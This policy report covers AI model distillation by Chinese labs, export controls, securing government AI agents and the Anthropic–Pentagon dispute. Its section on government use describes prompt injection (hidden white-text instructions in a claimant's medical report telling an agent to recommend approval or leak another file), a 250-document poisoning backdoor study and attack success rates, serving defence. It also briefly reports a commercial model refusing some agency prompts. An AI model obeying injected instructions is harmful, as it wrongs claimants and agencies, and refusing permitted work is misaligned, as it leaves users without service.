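To distil a stronger model, a developer chooses a skill, such as fixing software, and writes thousands or millions of prompts that call for it. The developer sends the prompts to the stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts.

Distillation is a standard technique. Companies use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and universities use it too. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to turn a small Meta model into a chatbot called Alpaca by training it on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model.

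American companies' terms of use forbid competitors from distilling their models without permission, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Unauthorized distillation is therefore closer to breach of contract than to theft, although using false identities makes it more serious than an ordinary breach.

### What American companies and officials allege

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had just surprised the industry. In February 2026, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models, but it did not publicly name a Chinese company.

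Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, has the most detailed figures. It accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Resellers provided much of the access, and one managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation traffic with genuine customers' requests. By October Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

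Anthropic holds the account records, so outsiders can't check them. Its case against MiniMax is probably the strongest. It matched the timing of the traffic to MiniMax's public product plans, and when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it has a motive to stress the threat, though not necessarily to invent it.

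On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

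Some of the details are wrong or badly worded. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither American model was on sale by then, and DeepSeek had released the original R1 and V3 by January 2025. Even if the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, the dates don't fit. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had released its weights for anyone to use. These mistakes don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists of models.

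OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on September 30, as reported by Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The point about the technique is fair, but it doesn't answer the evidence about false accounts. DeepSeek had earlier told scientific reviewers that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, though its base model may have picked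 up some AI-written text from the web.

### How much ability is transferred

Distillation works best for narrow skills with answers that a computer can check. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek described training a smaller model made by Alibaba on about 800,000 samples, mostly from R1. The smaller model solved 72.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same model by trial and error instead, it solved only 47%. DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, however, while American companies hide much of their models' reasoning from customers.

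Training a model on another model's answers helps less with subjects those answers don't cover. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested models trained on ChatGPT's answers. The models imitated its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but improved little on tasks that were rare in the training examples.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a more recent case. The American agencies say that the company trained it partly on data from Claude Fable 5. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes joint British and American government tests from July. In 41 attempts to exploit real software flaws, K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models averaged about 20 successes. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten tries, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. If the agencies are right, distillation still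 left K3 well behind at hacking. But Fable 5 blocks many requests about hacking, so its answers would have taught K3 less about that than about ordinary programming.

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how good their models would have been without distillation. Anthropic attributes the companies' progress to distillation "in significant part", which is a weaker claim than the agencies' that distillation is the core of it.

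Distillation also requires a good base model, skilled engineers and chips. Anthropic therefore argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports. That is partly right, but the copying step needs much less computing power than training a large model from scratch, so chip limits would restrict it less.

### Defences against distillation

Companies look for thousands of similar prompts arriving from accounts that share payment methods or are active at the same times. They also make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original, and has a small model shorten some of the text that Fable 5 writes between steps of a task. To test these measures, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts with and without them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the models clearly learned less about programming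 and hacking from the protected transcripts, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the measures as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points out that competitors can also buy conversations other people have had with a model, which is harder to stop than direct querying. The developer may see only a genuine customer asking genuine questions.

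Better defences could also shift the problem. Anthropic expects that as distillation becomes harder and more expensive, stealing the weights will become more attractive.

### The government's help for companies

The National Security Agency set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI from foreign states. President Trump gave it a larger role on June 5, 2026, when he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum mostly about the government's own use of AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted agencies to protect leading models and the data centres that run them.

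The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with willing companies through the centre. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage practice attacks, help vet staff, make data centres more secure and support research that companies can't do alone. The memorandum lists "malicious distillation attacks" as one of the threats.

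The memorandum doesn't require the agencies to announce a partnership or name a partner, so the lack of an announcement would not show that they missed the deadline. The September advisory is an example of the intelligence sharing the White House wants, but the agencies addressed it to the whole industry, so it isn't evidence of a partnership with any particular company.

The government may be able to help companies most with vetting job applicants. A company can interview an applicant's references, but it can't search classified files for a connection to a foreign intelligence service. These checks could produce the same false alarms that affect research grants, and many AI engineers were born abroad.

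Under an executive order of June 2, the NSA also decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can then volunteer them for government review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) adds that they can do so up to 30 days before release. The review mainly concerns a model's hacking abilities. If a developer sends the weights instead of providing access through an account, the government will have another copy to protect.

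### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to send the unpublished weights of the most capable AI models to most countries. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

A year later the Commerce Department was stricter with one company. In June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, it ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. By August, Anthropic was offering Fable 5,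 one of its most capable models, to the public.

The 2025 rule would have controlled the transfer of weights, which does little against distillation because a distiller doesn't need the weights. The 2026 order covered use of the models, so it could also affect distillation. But a company that can't tell which users are foreign will have trouble complying with such an order without blocking everyone, and a distiller working through a reseller may appear to be American.

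The ordinary export rules also apply. They exempt published weights but generally require a licence to send unpublished weights to an embargoed country or an organization on the Entity List. The June order shows that Commerce can impose much wider requirements on a particular company at short notice.

### Models trained with public money

Universities release many of the models they train with federal grants, so a thief gains little except a few months' head start. For these models, tampering before release is usually the greater danger. Theft matters more if a model was trained on controlled photographs, patient records or weapons data, because the weights may contain parts of that material.

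A university can't protect a small research model the way Anthropic protects Claude. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. At 10 megabits per second, someone could copy it in about three hours, probably before anyone had read an alarm. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a protected model is much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave, which is often untrue of a small research model.

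A university with a sensitive model could keep the weights in a research enclave and let approved people query it there, without giving anyone a copy. The university would need two people to approve each export and someone on duty to monitor the alarms. If it couldn't pay for that, it could ask a national laboratory to host the model. These measures would stop the most likely thefts, such as a student copying the weights to a faster computer or an intruder using a stolen password, but they wouldn't provide level 5 security.

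The national laboratories are better prepared because some of them already run classified computers on separate networks. But the Genesis Mission connects laboratories and outside partners, while the draft level 5 standard would require each set of weights to stay in one building. The Energy Department could share most Genesis models widely and keep a few of the most sensitive in a single laboratory, but it would have to choose which models to restrict before training began.

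NSPM-11 offers its partnerships to "private-sector companies" and doesn't mention universities. The Energy Department is one of the responsible agencies, so its laboratories may still contribute or benefit. A university group that needs help vetting staff or testing its defences would have to get that help through a funder or a company.

Defences against distillation can also hinder academic research. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because distillers often exploited them. Scientists who study how models reason now see summaries of that reasoning instead of the original text. The NSA and its partners also advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A university team that sends a model 50,000 similar prompts to test it for bias could easily look suspicious, and might then unknowingly publish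 results based on altered answers.

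## Securing AI systems in government use

Outsiders can manipulate an AI system sold to an agency even if the developer has fully secured the model's weights. An agency using a model connects it to agency records, lets it read outside documents, and may let it send messages or change files. An attacker can exploit any of these connections without access to the weights.

Suppose a federal benefits agency buys an AI agent to help with disability claims. The agent reads the letters and medical reports that claimants send, looks up their records and drafts a decision, which an official checks and signs.

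### What can go wrong

An attacker may have tampered with a model before the agency bought it. In October 2025, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 doctored documents in the training data could plant a hidden fault in a model. A model with 13 billion weights needed about as many as one with 600 million, although it was trained on far more clean text. The fault only made the model write gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase, and the experiment didn't show whether an attacker could as easily train a model to approve certain claims. The agency usually can't check for doctored documents, because developers of the leading models rarely disclose their training data.

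Once the agent is running, a claimant can attack it by submitting a document that contains instructions to the agent, a technique called prompt injection. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it reads in one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, someone could add a line to a medical report telling the agent to recommend approval or to copy another claimant's file into its reply. If the line is in white type, the official who opens the report won't notice it.

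The agent can also leak information it has accessed without any attacker, for example by quoting one person's diagnosis in a letter to another. Staff can leak information too, by pasting files into a chatbot that the agency doesn't control. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, which leads the defence of civilian agencies' networks, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents weren't classified, and automatic alarms detected the uploads.

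The agency also depends on companies it may never have heard of. The seller of the agent probably rents the model from one firm and computers from another, and builds on free software from dozens more. In some common file formats, just opening a model file can run code hidden in it.

Finally, the service can stop or change. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. The government can also cause an outage. In June, a Commerce Department licensing order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

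### How often attacks succeed

NIST tested prompt injection in January 2025, using simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tools. Its testers gave an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ordinary task and hid hostile instructions in something it had to read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Because a model doesn't respond the same way every time, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% for a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts.

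The largest tests are public contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In one held in spring 2025, participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. In a later contest, with results published in 2026, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that agents would read. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and didn't mention it to the user. About 8,600 attempts succeeded, including some against each of the 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

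Attackers can try repeatedly, so a rate of 0.5%, though excellent for a single attempt, is less reassuring in practice. Anthropic's launch figures for Opus 4.5, which come from a different set of Gray Swan attacks, show how the success rate rises with repeated attempts. The last column is calculated by assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
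|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly than the calculated one, so the model seems to resist some attacks however often they are repeated. But an attacker who can send the benefits agency a hundred letters still has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Developers have since replaced these models, which all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. Attackers also adapt to defences. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tailored attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

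The agency therefore shouldn't rely on the model to spot a hostile instruction. To steal a file through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads outsiders' text, has access to private data and can send information out. The claims agent needs the first two abilities to do its job, but the agency can remove the third by letting the agent write drafts only to an internal folder. It can limit the damage further by giving the agent access to one claimant's records at a time. The official's signature is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because someone who approves eighty drafts a day will stop reading them closely.

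Agencies seldom publish details of security incidents, so contests are a better guide to the risk than the public record of attacks on federal systems. Software that many agencies use has had at least one serious near miss. In June 2025 the security company Aim disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out internal data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customer had been affected.

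### A civilian system from purchase to retirement

The benefits agency's main security law is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). It makes each agency head responsible for protecting that agency's systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees the agencies, and in April 2025 it issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 on using it and M-25-22 on buying it.

| Stage | What people check | Who checks | Main rule |
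|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Who may use the agency's data, and whether the agency could change suppliers | Contracting staff and AI specialists | M-25-22 |
| Cloud approval | Security of the supplier's service | Usually an outside assessor | FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services |
| Permission to operate | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A senior agency official | FISMA and NIST's catalogue of security controls |
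| Testing before use | Whether the agent works for this task, and whom it could harm | Programme staff and the chief AI officer | M-25-21 |
| Daily use | Unpatched flaws, odd activity, falling accuracy | The agency's security and programme staff | CISA directives, M-25-21 |
| Incident | What happened and who has to know | The agency, with CISA | FISMA |
| Retirement | That accounts are closed, data erased and official records kept | The system's owner and records staff | NIST guidance, federal records law |

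At the first stage, the agency has to make sure the contract bars the supplier from training its commercial models on the agency's non-public data without explicit consent. Adding this term before signing is much easier than finding out later which models were trained on, for example, claimants' medical reports.

OMB counts AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as whether they get benefits, even if a person signs off on the decision. An agency that uses an AI agent to handle benefits claims must therefore test it under realistic conditions, write an impact assessment, train the staff who use it, keep monitoring it and give claimants a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements for AI already in use. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, but otherwise the agency must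 stop using a system that doesn't comply.

Most of the older checks cover the computers around the model. An assessor can confirm that a cloud provider encrypts its storage without learning whether a line of hidden white text would redirect the agent. To try to close this gap, NIST published a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning in March 2025. That August, it proposed adapting its catalogue of controls to five kinds of AI use, including single agents and groups of agents working together. Its general framework for managing AI risk is voluntary.

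CISA's directives suit ordinary software better than AI models. If attackers are exploiting a known flaw in a server, CISA can give civilian agencies two weeks to install the fix, or less in an emergency. There is no comparable fix for prompt injection. The supplier can train a new version that resists more attacks, but that version may also produce different assessments of medical evidence, so the agency should repeat its tests before switching.

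If an attack succeeds, the agency's security team must notify CISA within an hour of identifying it, and Congress within a week if the incident is a major one. Investigators then need a record of every document the AI agent read and every action it took. Without that record, they may never find out which letter contained the instruction.

### National security systems

If an intelligence agency buys the same agent to read captured documents on a classified network, the system's rules come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), not from OMB's two memoranda or CISA's directives. President Trump signed NSPM-12 on June 12, and it replaced a 1990 directive and President Biden's 2022 memorandum.

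NSPM-12 re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it, and its four members represent the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the NSA. The committee sets minimum security requirements for all national security systems, wherever they are, and the agencies that own them must comply. It can also order an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system from a particular threat.

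The director of the NSA can issue the same kind of emergency directive if there is a substantial threat or intelligence that an adversary intends to attack. These directives also cover systems that a contractor runs for an agency. If the NSA learned that someone had tampered with the agent's model, it could order the intelligence agency to disconnect the agent that day. The NSA also sets minimum encryption standards and tests the equipment that moves data between networks of different classification levels.

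A national security system must meet or exceed NIST's standards unless the committee decides otherwise, so the military doesn't have to write a complete set of its own. This works well for encryption and login checks. How the rule applies to AI is less clear, because much of NIST's AI guidance is voluntary and perhaps not a "standard" at all. NSPM-12 hardly mentions AI.

A sentence near the end weakens all of this by requiring that the committee's measures not "impede the conduct or support" of military or intelligence activities. A commander who finds a security requirement inconvenient could try to argue that it impedes such activities.

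The buyer also vets the supplier more closely than a civilian agency would. Anthropic's clearance to support top secret work took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The supplier sees very little on a classified network. The government's version of Claude keeps risk scores for the prompts it receives, but Anthropic can't read the scores or intervene. That protects secrets, but the agency must catch attacks on the model without help from the people who know it best.

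### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before NSPM-12, the president signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It deals more with the hacking abilities of new models than with attacks on the government's own AI.

Section 2 directs the committee, the Pentagon and CISA to prioritise defending their respective systems. The committee and the Pentagon need only take "appropriate and expeditious action", which is vague. CISA has the more concrete tasks of issuing directives, expanding AI-based defensive tools, and helping agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals get access to security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

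The order requires the Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its members would divide up the search for software flaws, confirm what they find and decide which to fix first. Dividing the search would keep companies from wasting time reporting the same flaw, and setting priorities matters because AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them. The clearinghouse would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service, and the order doesn't specify how to protect it.

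Section 3 sets up the NSA's classified tests for the most capable models and the voluntary review before their release. The government must protect any model it receives, including against insiders. The order explicitly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models. Section 4 asks the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

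### NSPM-11's security clauses

Section 2 of NSPM-11, the June 5 memorandum on military and intelligence AI, requires agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines a controllable system as one that can be monitored and corrected when needed. The section also contains the rule on disabling systems, which became part of the dispute with Anthropic.

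Section 3 calls for a policy governing AI on national security systems that follows OMB's civilian rules as closely as is appropriate, and for a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with section 2. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

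Section 5 contains most of the technical security work. The intelligence director, the Pentagon and the NSA must write a joint strategy with baseline security practices for AI and standardize how agencies test AI. Section 4 adds a test range and has agencies exchange data and models across their separate secure networks. This exchange avoids duplicated work but could spread a tampered model from one agency to another.

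### Which deadlines did agencies meet?

All the deadlines in the executive order and NSPM-11 have passed. The table includes the main ones from NSPM-12, which has its own timetable.

| Due in 2026 | Source | Task | Could outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2 (30 days) | Order 14409 | Committee and Pentagon prioritize cyber defence | Hardly, since no product is specified |
| July 2 (30 days) | Order 14409 | CISA directives; Treasury clearinghouse; OMB search for grant money | Yes for the directives, which CISA normally publishes |
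| July 12 (30 days) | NSPM-12 | New operating procedures for the committee | Perhaps |
| August 1 (60 days) | Order 14409 | Model tests and voluntary review; more cybersecurity hiring | Partly, since the tests are classified |
| August 11 (60 days) | NSPM-12 | Committee's priorities; NSA advice on incident reporting | Perhaps |
| September 3 (90 days) | NSPM-11 | Weapons directive; AI governance policy; computing roadmap; classified annex | Yes for the weapons directive, no for the annex |
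| September 10 (90 days) | NSPM-12 | Review of old policies; report on classified cloud services | Perhaps |
| October 3 (120 days) | NSPM-11 | Faster buying; company partnerships; model exchanges; security baseline; test methods; reserve of outside experts; training | Partly |
| October 10 (120 days) | NSPM-12 | Request to cloud providers for secure settings | Hardly |

Some of NSPM-12's later steps depend on earlier ones, so if each step took the full time allowed, agencies would have until December 9 to adopt the new incident-reporting rules.

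A passed deadline doesn't prove that anyone did the work, and neither the order nor the memoranda require agencies to announce that they have finished. Officials could meet the October deadline for the security baseline and the test methods by submitting drafts to the White House, even if the drafts are never published. NSPM-12 is some evidence of action on national security systems within the first 30 days, although the president issued it, not the committee to which the order had given the job.

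The evidence is better on buying from several suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, told reporters on September 10 that the Pentagon's classified systems were moving to a range of models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That was the intended result of NSPM-11, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon had revised its buying procedures as the memorandum requires. Most of the other tasks are best treated as unconfirmed rather than missed.

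### The 2026 defence act

Congress had already given the Pentagon a similar task in the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The policy must cover a system's whole life and address tampering, prompt injection, data leakage and attempts to extract a model.

A second provision requires a security framework for the AI the department buys, including protection against insiders, poisoned data and compromised suppliers. Contractors would eventually have to comply as a condition of their contracts. Congress wanted the framework to build on existing schemes such as CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. The Pentagon has since suspended outside CMMC assessments, so for now an AI supplier might assess itself.

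The act also orders the department to remove AI made by DeepSeek and certain other companies linked to China and other adversaries. It sets up a team to develop a common way of assessing models by June 2027. A ban on named suppliers is simple to enforce when staff open an app, but harder when a contractor has built a product on a downloaded open-weight model without disclosing it, since the model may no longer carry its maker's name.

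### Speed against assurance

In NSPM-11, the president asks for both the newest models "without delay" and rigorous testing. The timetable favours speed, because faster buying and the basic security practices were due on the same day in October. An agency that moved early could have bought and connected a model before anyone had settled the minimum protections for it.

Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift away from putting governance first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. Two former national security officials are more favourable in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first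 chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change from the Biden policy but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the accountability provisions.

Delay also creates security risks. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, didn't let the official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. Those limits remove most of what prompt injection attacks depend on, but staff who find the approved tool useless are more likely to paste a document into a better, unapproved one.

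A sensible compromise is to approve models quickly for reading and drafting, but take longer to approve uses that let them send or delete things or make decisions. The benefits agency could have its claims agent drafting letters within weeks, then spend the next year testing whether the agent can safely send them.

### Who can switch a system off

Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They can do this "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can bind a supplier but not a foreign hacker, so agencies must rely on ordinary security to meet the part of the rule about adversaries, and they cannot meet it completely.

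A supplier's control over a model depends on where the model runs. If an agency uses it over the internet, the company can change it overnight or close the account. If the weights are stored on a classified network, the company may have no access to them. The agency then has to install updates itself, and a requirement for prior approval can delay urgent security fixes as well as the changes it was meant to catch. The agency also needs its own way to shut the system down, because a system that nobody can disable is not controllable as the memorandum uses the term.

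The rule is less clear about contract terms. If a supplier can't touch the model but its contract forbids certain uses, the company could be seen as preventing use or as setting conditions the government was free to reject. The distinction matters because a company that repeatedly acts against the policy can lose all its contracts. In its advice to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements.

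### The dispute with Anthropic

The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons without a person, and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

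The Pentagon held that the military decides how to use its tools within the law and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. When the deadline passed, he announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

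Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The government had at first argued that Anthropic might have backdoor access to its models after delivery, but by the time of the ruling it had retreated from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the government had not given Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

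Supporters of the government think she missed the practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) argues that commanders face uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at a think tank close to the administration and had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case.

The government won that case on September 25, when two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion of Claude under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The decision leaves the Pentagon with a valid ground for keeping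 Claude out, but it doesn't overturn Lin's, which concerned a different statute.

The evidence for sabotage is weak. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its two restrictions and couldn't see how the military used the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with the company after calling it a danger. The government's argument about dependence is stronger. Michael told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind. The government can solve that problem by buying from several companies, without declaring one of them a security risk.

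It also makes a model easier to retire. Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by September 10, more than six months after the designation, and would move the rest by the end of the month. An agency facing a real threat of sabotage would have wanted to finish sooner.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials supported the request in a legal brief. Vincent reported their warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

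Even a final judgment may settle only whether the Pentagon used its powers properly, and leave open whether a company, the president or Congress should set the limits on military AI. Nguyen wants Congress to set them, starting with the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance that the president has already accepted in NSPM-11.

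## Weighing publication against misuse

Agencies know how easily hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent because researchers attacked test systems and published their methods, which attackers can also read. A scientist with such a finding can publish it immediately, delay it, share it with a few people or keep it secret. The government mostly leaves the choice to the scientist, because NSDD-189 keeps unclassified fundamental research open and courts rarely allow orders blocking publication of a private paper.

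The right choice depends mainly on four questions:

- Would the finding help defenders more than attackers?
- How soon would attackers discover it anyway?
- Can defenders act on it in time?
- Can the people who know about it keep it secret?

A flaw in a web browser is a fairly easy case. The person who finds it usually tells the browser's maker privately and publishes about 90 days later. The maker can often write a fix within weeks and install it on most computers automatically. The deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the flaw, and keeping it secret for years would not reliably protect users, because somebody else may well find it.

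### The comparison with software flaws

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that AI researchers borrowed their ideas about disclosure from software security without checking whether they fit. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing text, because it feared a flood of fake news and fake reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics of the decision also drew their arguments from that field. A University of Washington team published Grover, a model built to write fake news, on the grounds that attackers could easily build their own and defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

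Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the fix is inexpensive, complete and easy to distribute. Many misuses of AI exploit human habits, which are much harder to fix. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to run on ordinary calls and would wrongly flag some of them. Attackers can also train their models to fool a detector.

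Shevlane and Dafoe add that a paper most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the finding but not to discover it themselves. It may therefore do little for a strong state laboratory or an amateur. Releasing code brings less skilled people into the zone, and releasing weights brings in people who couldn't afford to train the model. Some defenders are large technology companies with many AI researchers, so they may need the paper less than attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than it does in software security. They leave out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, so a paper they would judge harmful to security can still be worth releasing.

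One common argument for publishing is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this because every research group could use the same excuse, and they ask researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is a good answer if the field can agree on a rule, but it is less convincing when the other group is a Chinese laboratory that would publish regardless of what American scientists agreed.

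The comparison has also changed since 2020. Officials are now very worried about AI that can hack, and the flaws it exploits are in software, which suggests that disclosure should work better than Shevlane and Dafoe feared. But software has become harder to defend. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI agents can now find the same flaw independently and cheaply, and that attackers can turn a newly released fix into a working attack within hours, which used to take days or weeks. Keeping a flaw secret for ninety days therefore gives less protection than it used to.

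### Whom does withholding delay?

Another reply to Shevlane and Dafoe is that the risk of an open-weight model should be compared with the risk from the substitutes people can already get, as Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024. Commey (2026) models part of this argument mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starting from the idea that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get a similar one.

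Commey compares four policies a developer can follow: keep the model on its own servers and control access, give it to selected defenders first and release it later, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with hardly any. He divides the people affected into sophisticated attackers such as state agencies, opportunists who would use only what is free and easy, and a large, scattered population of defenders.

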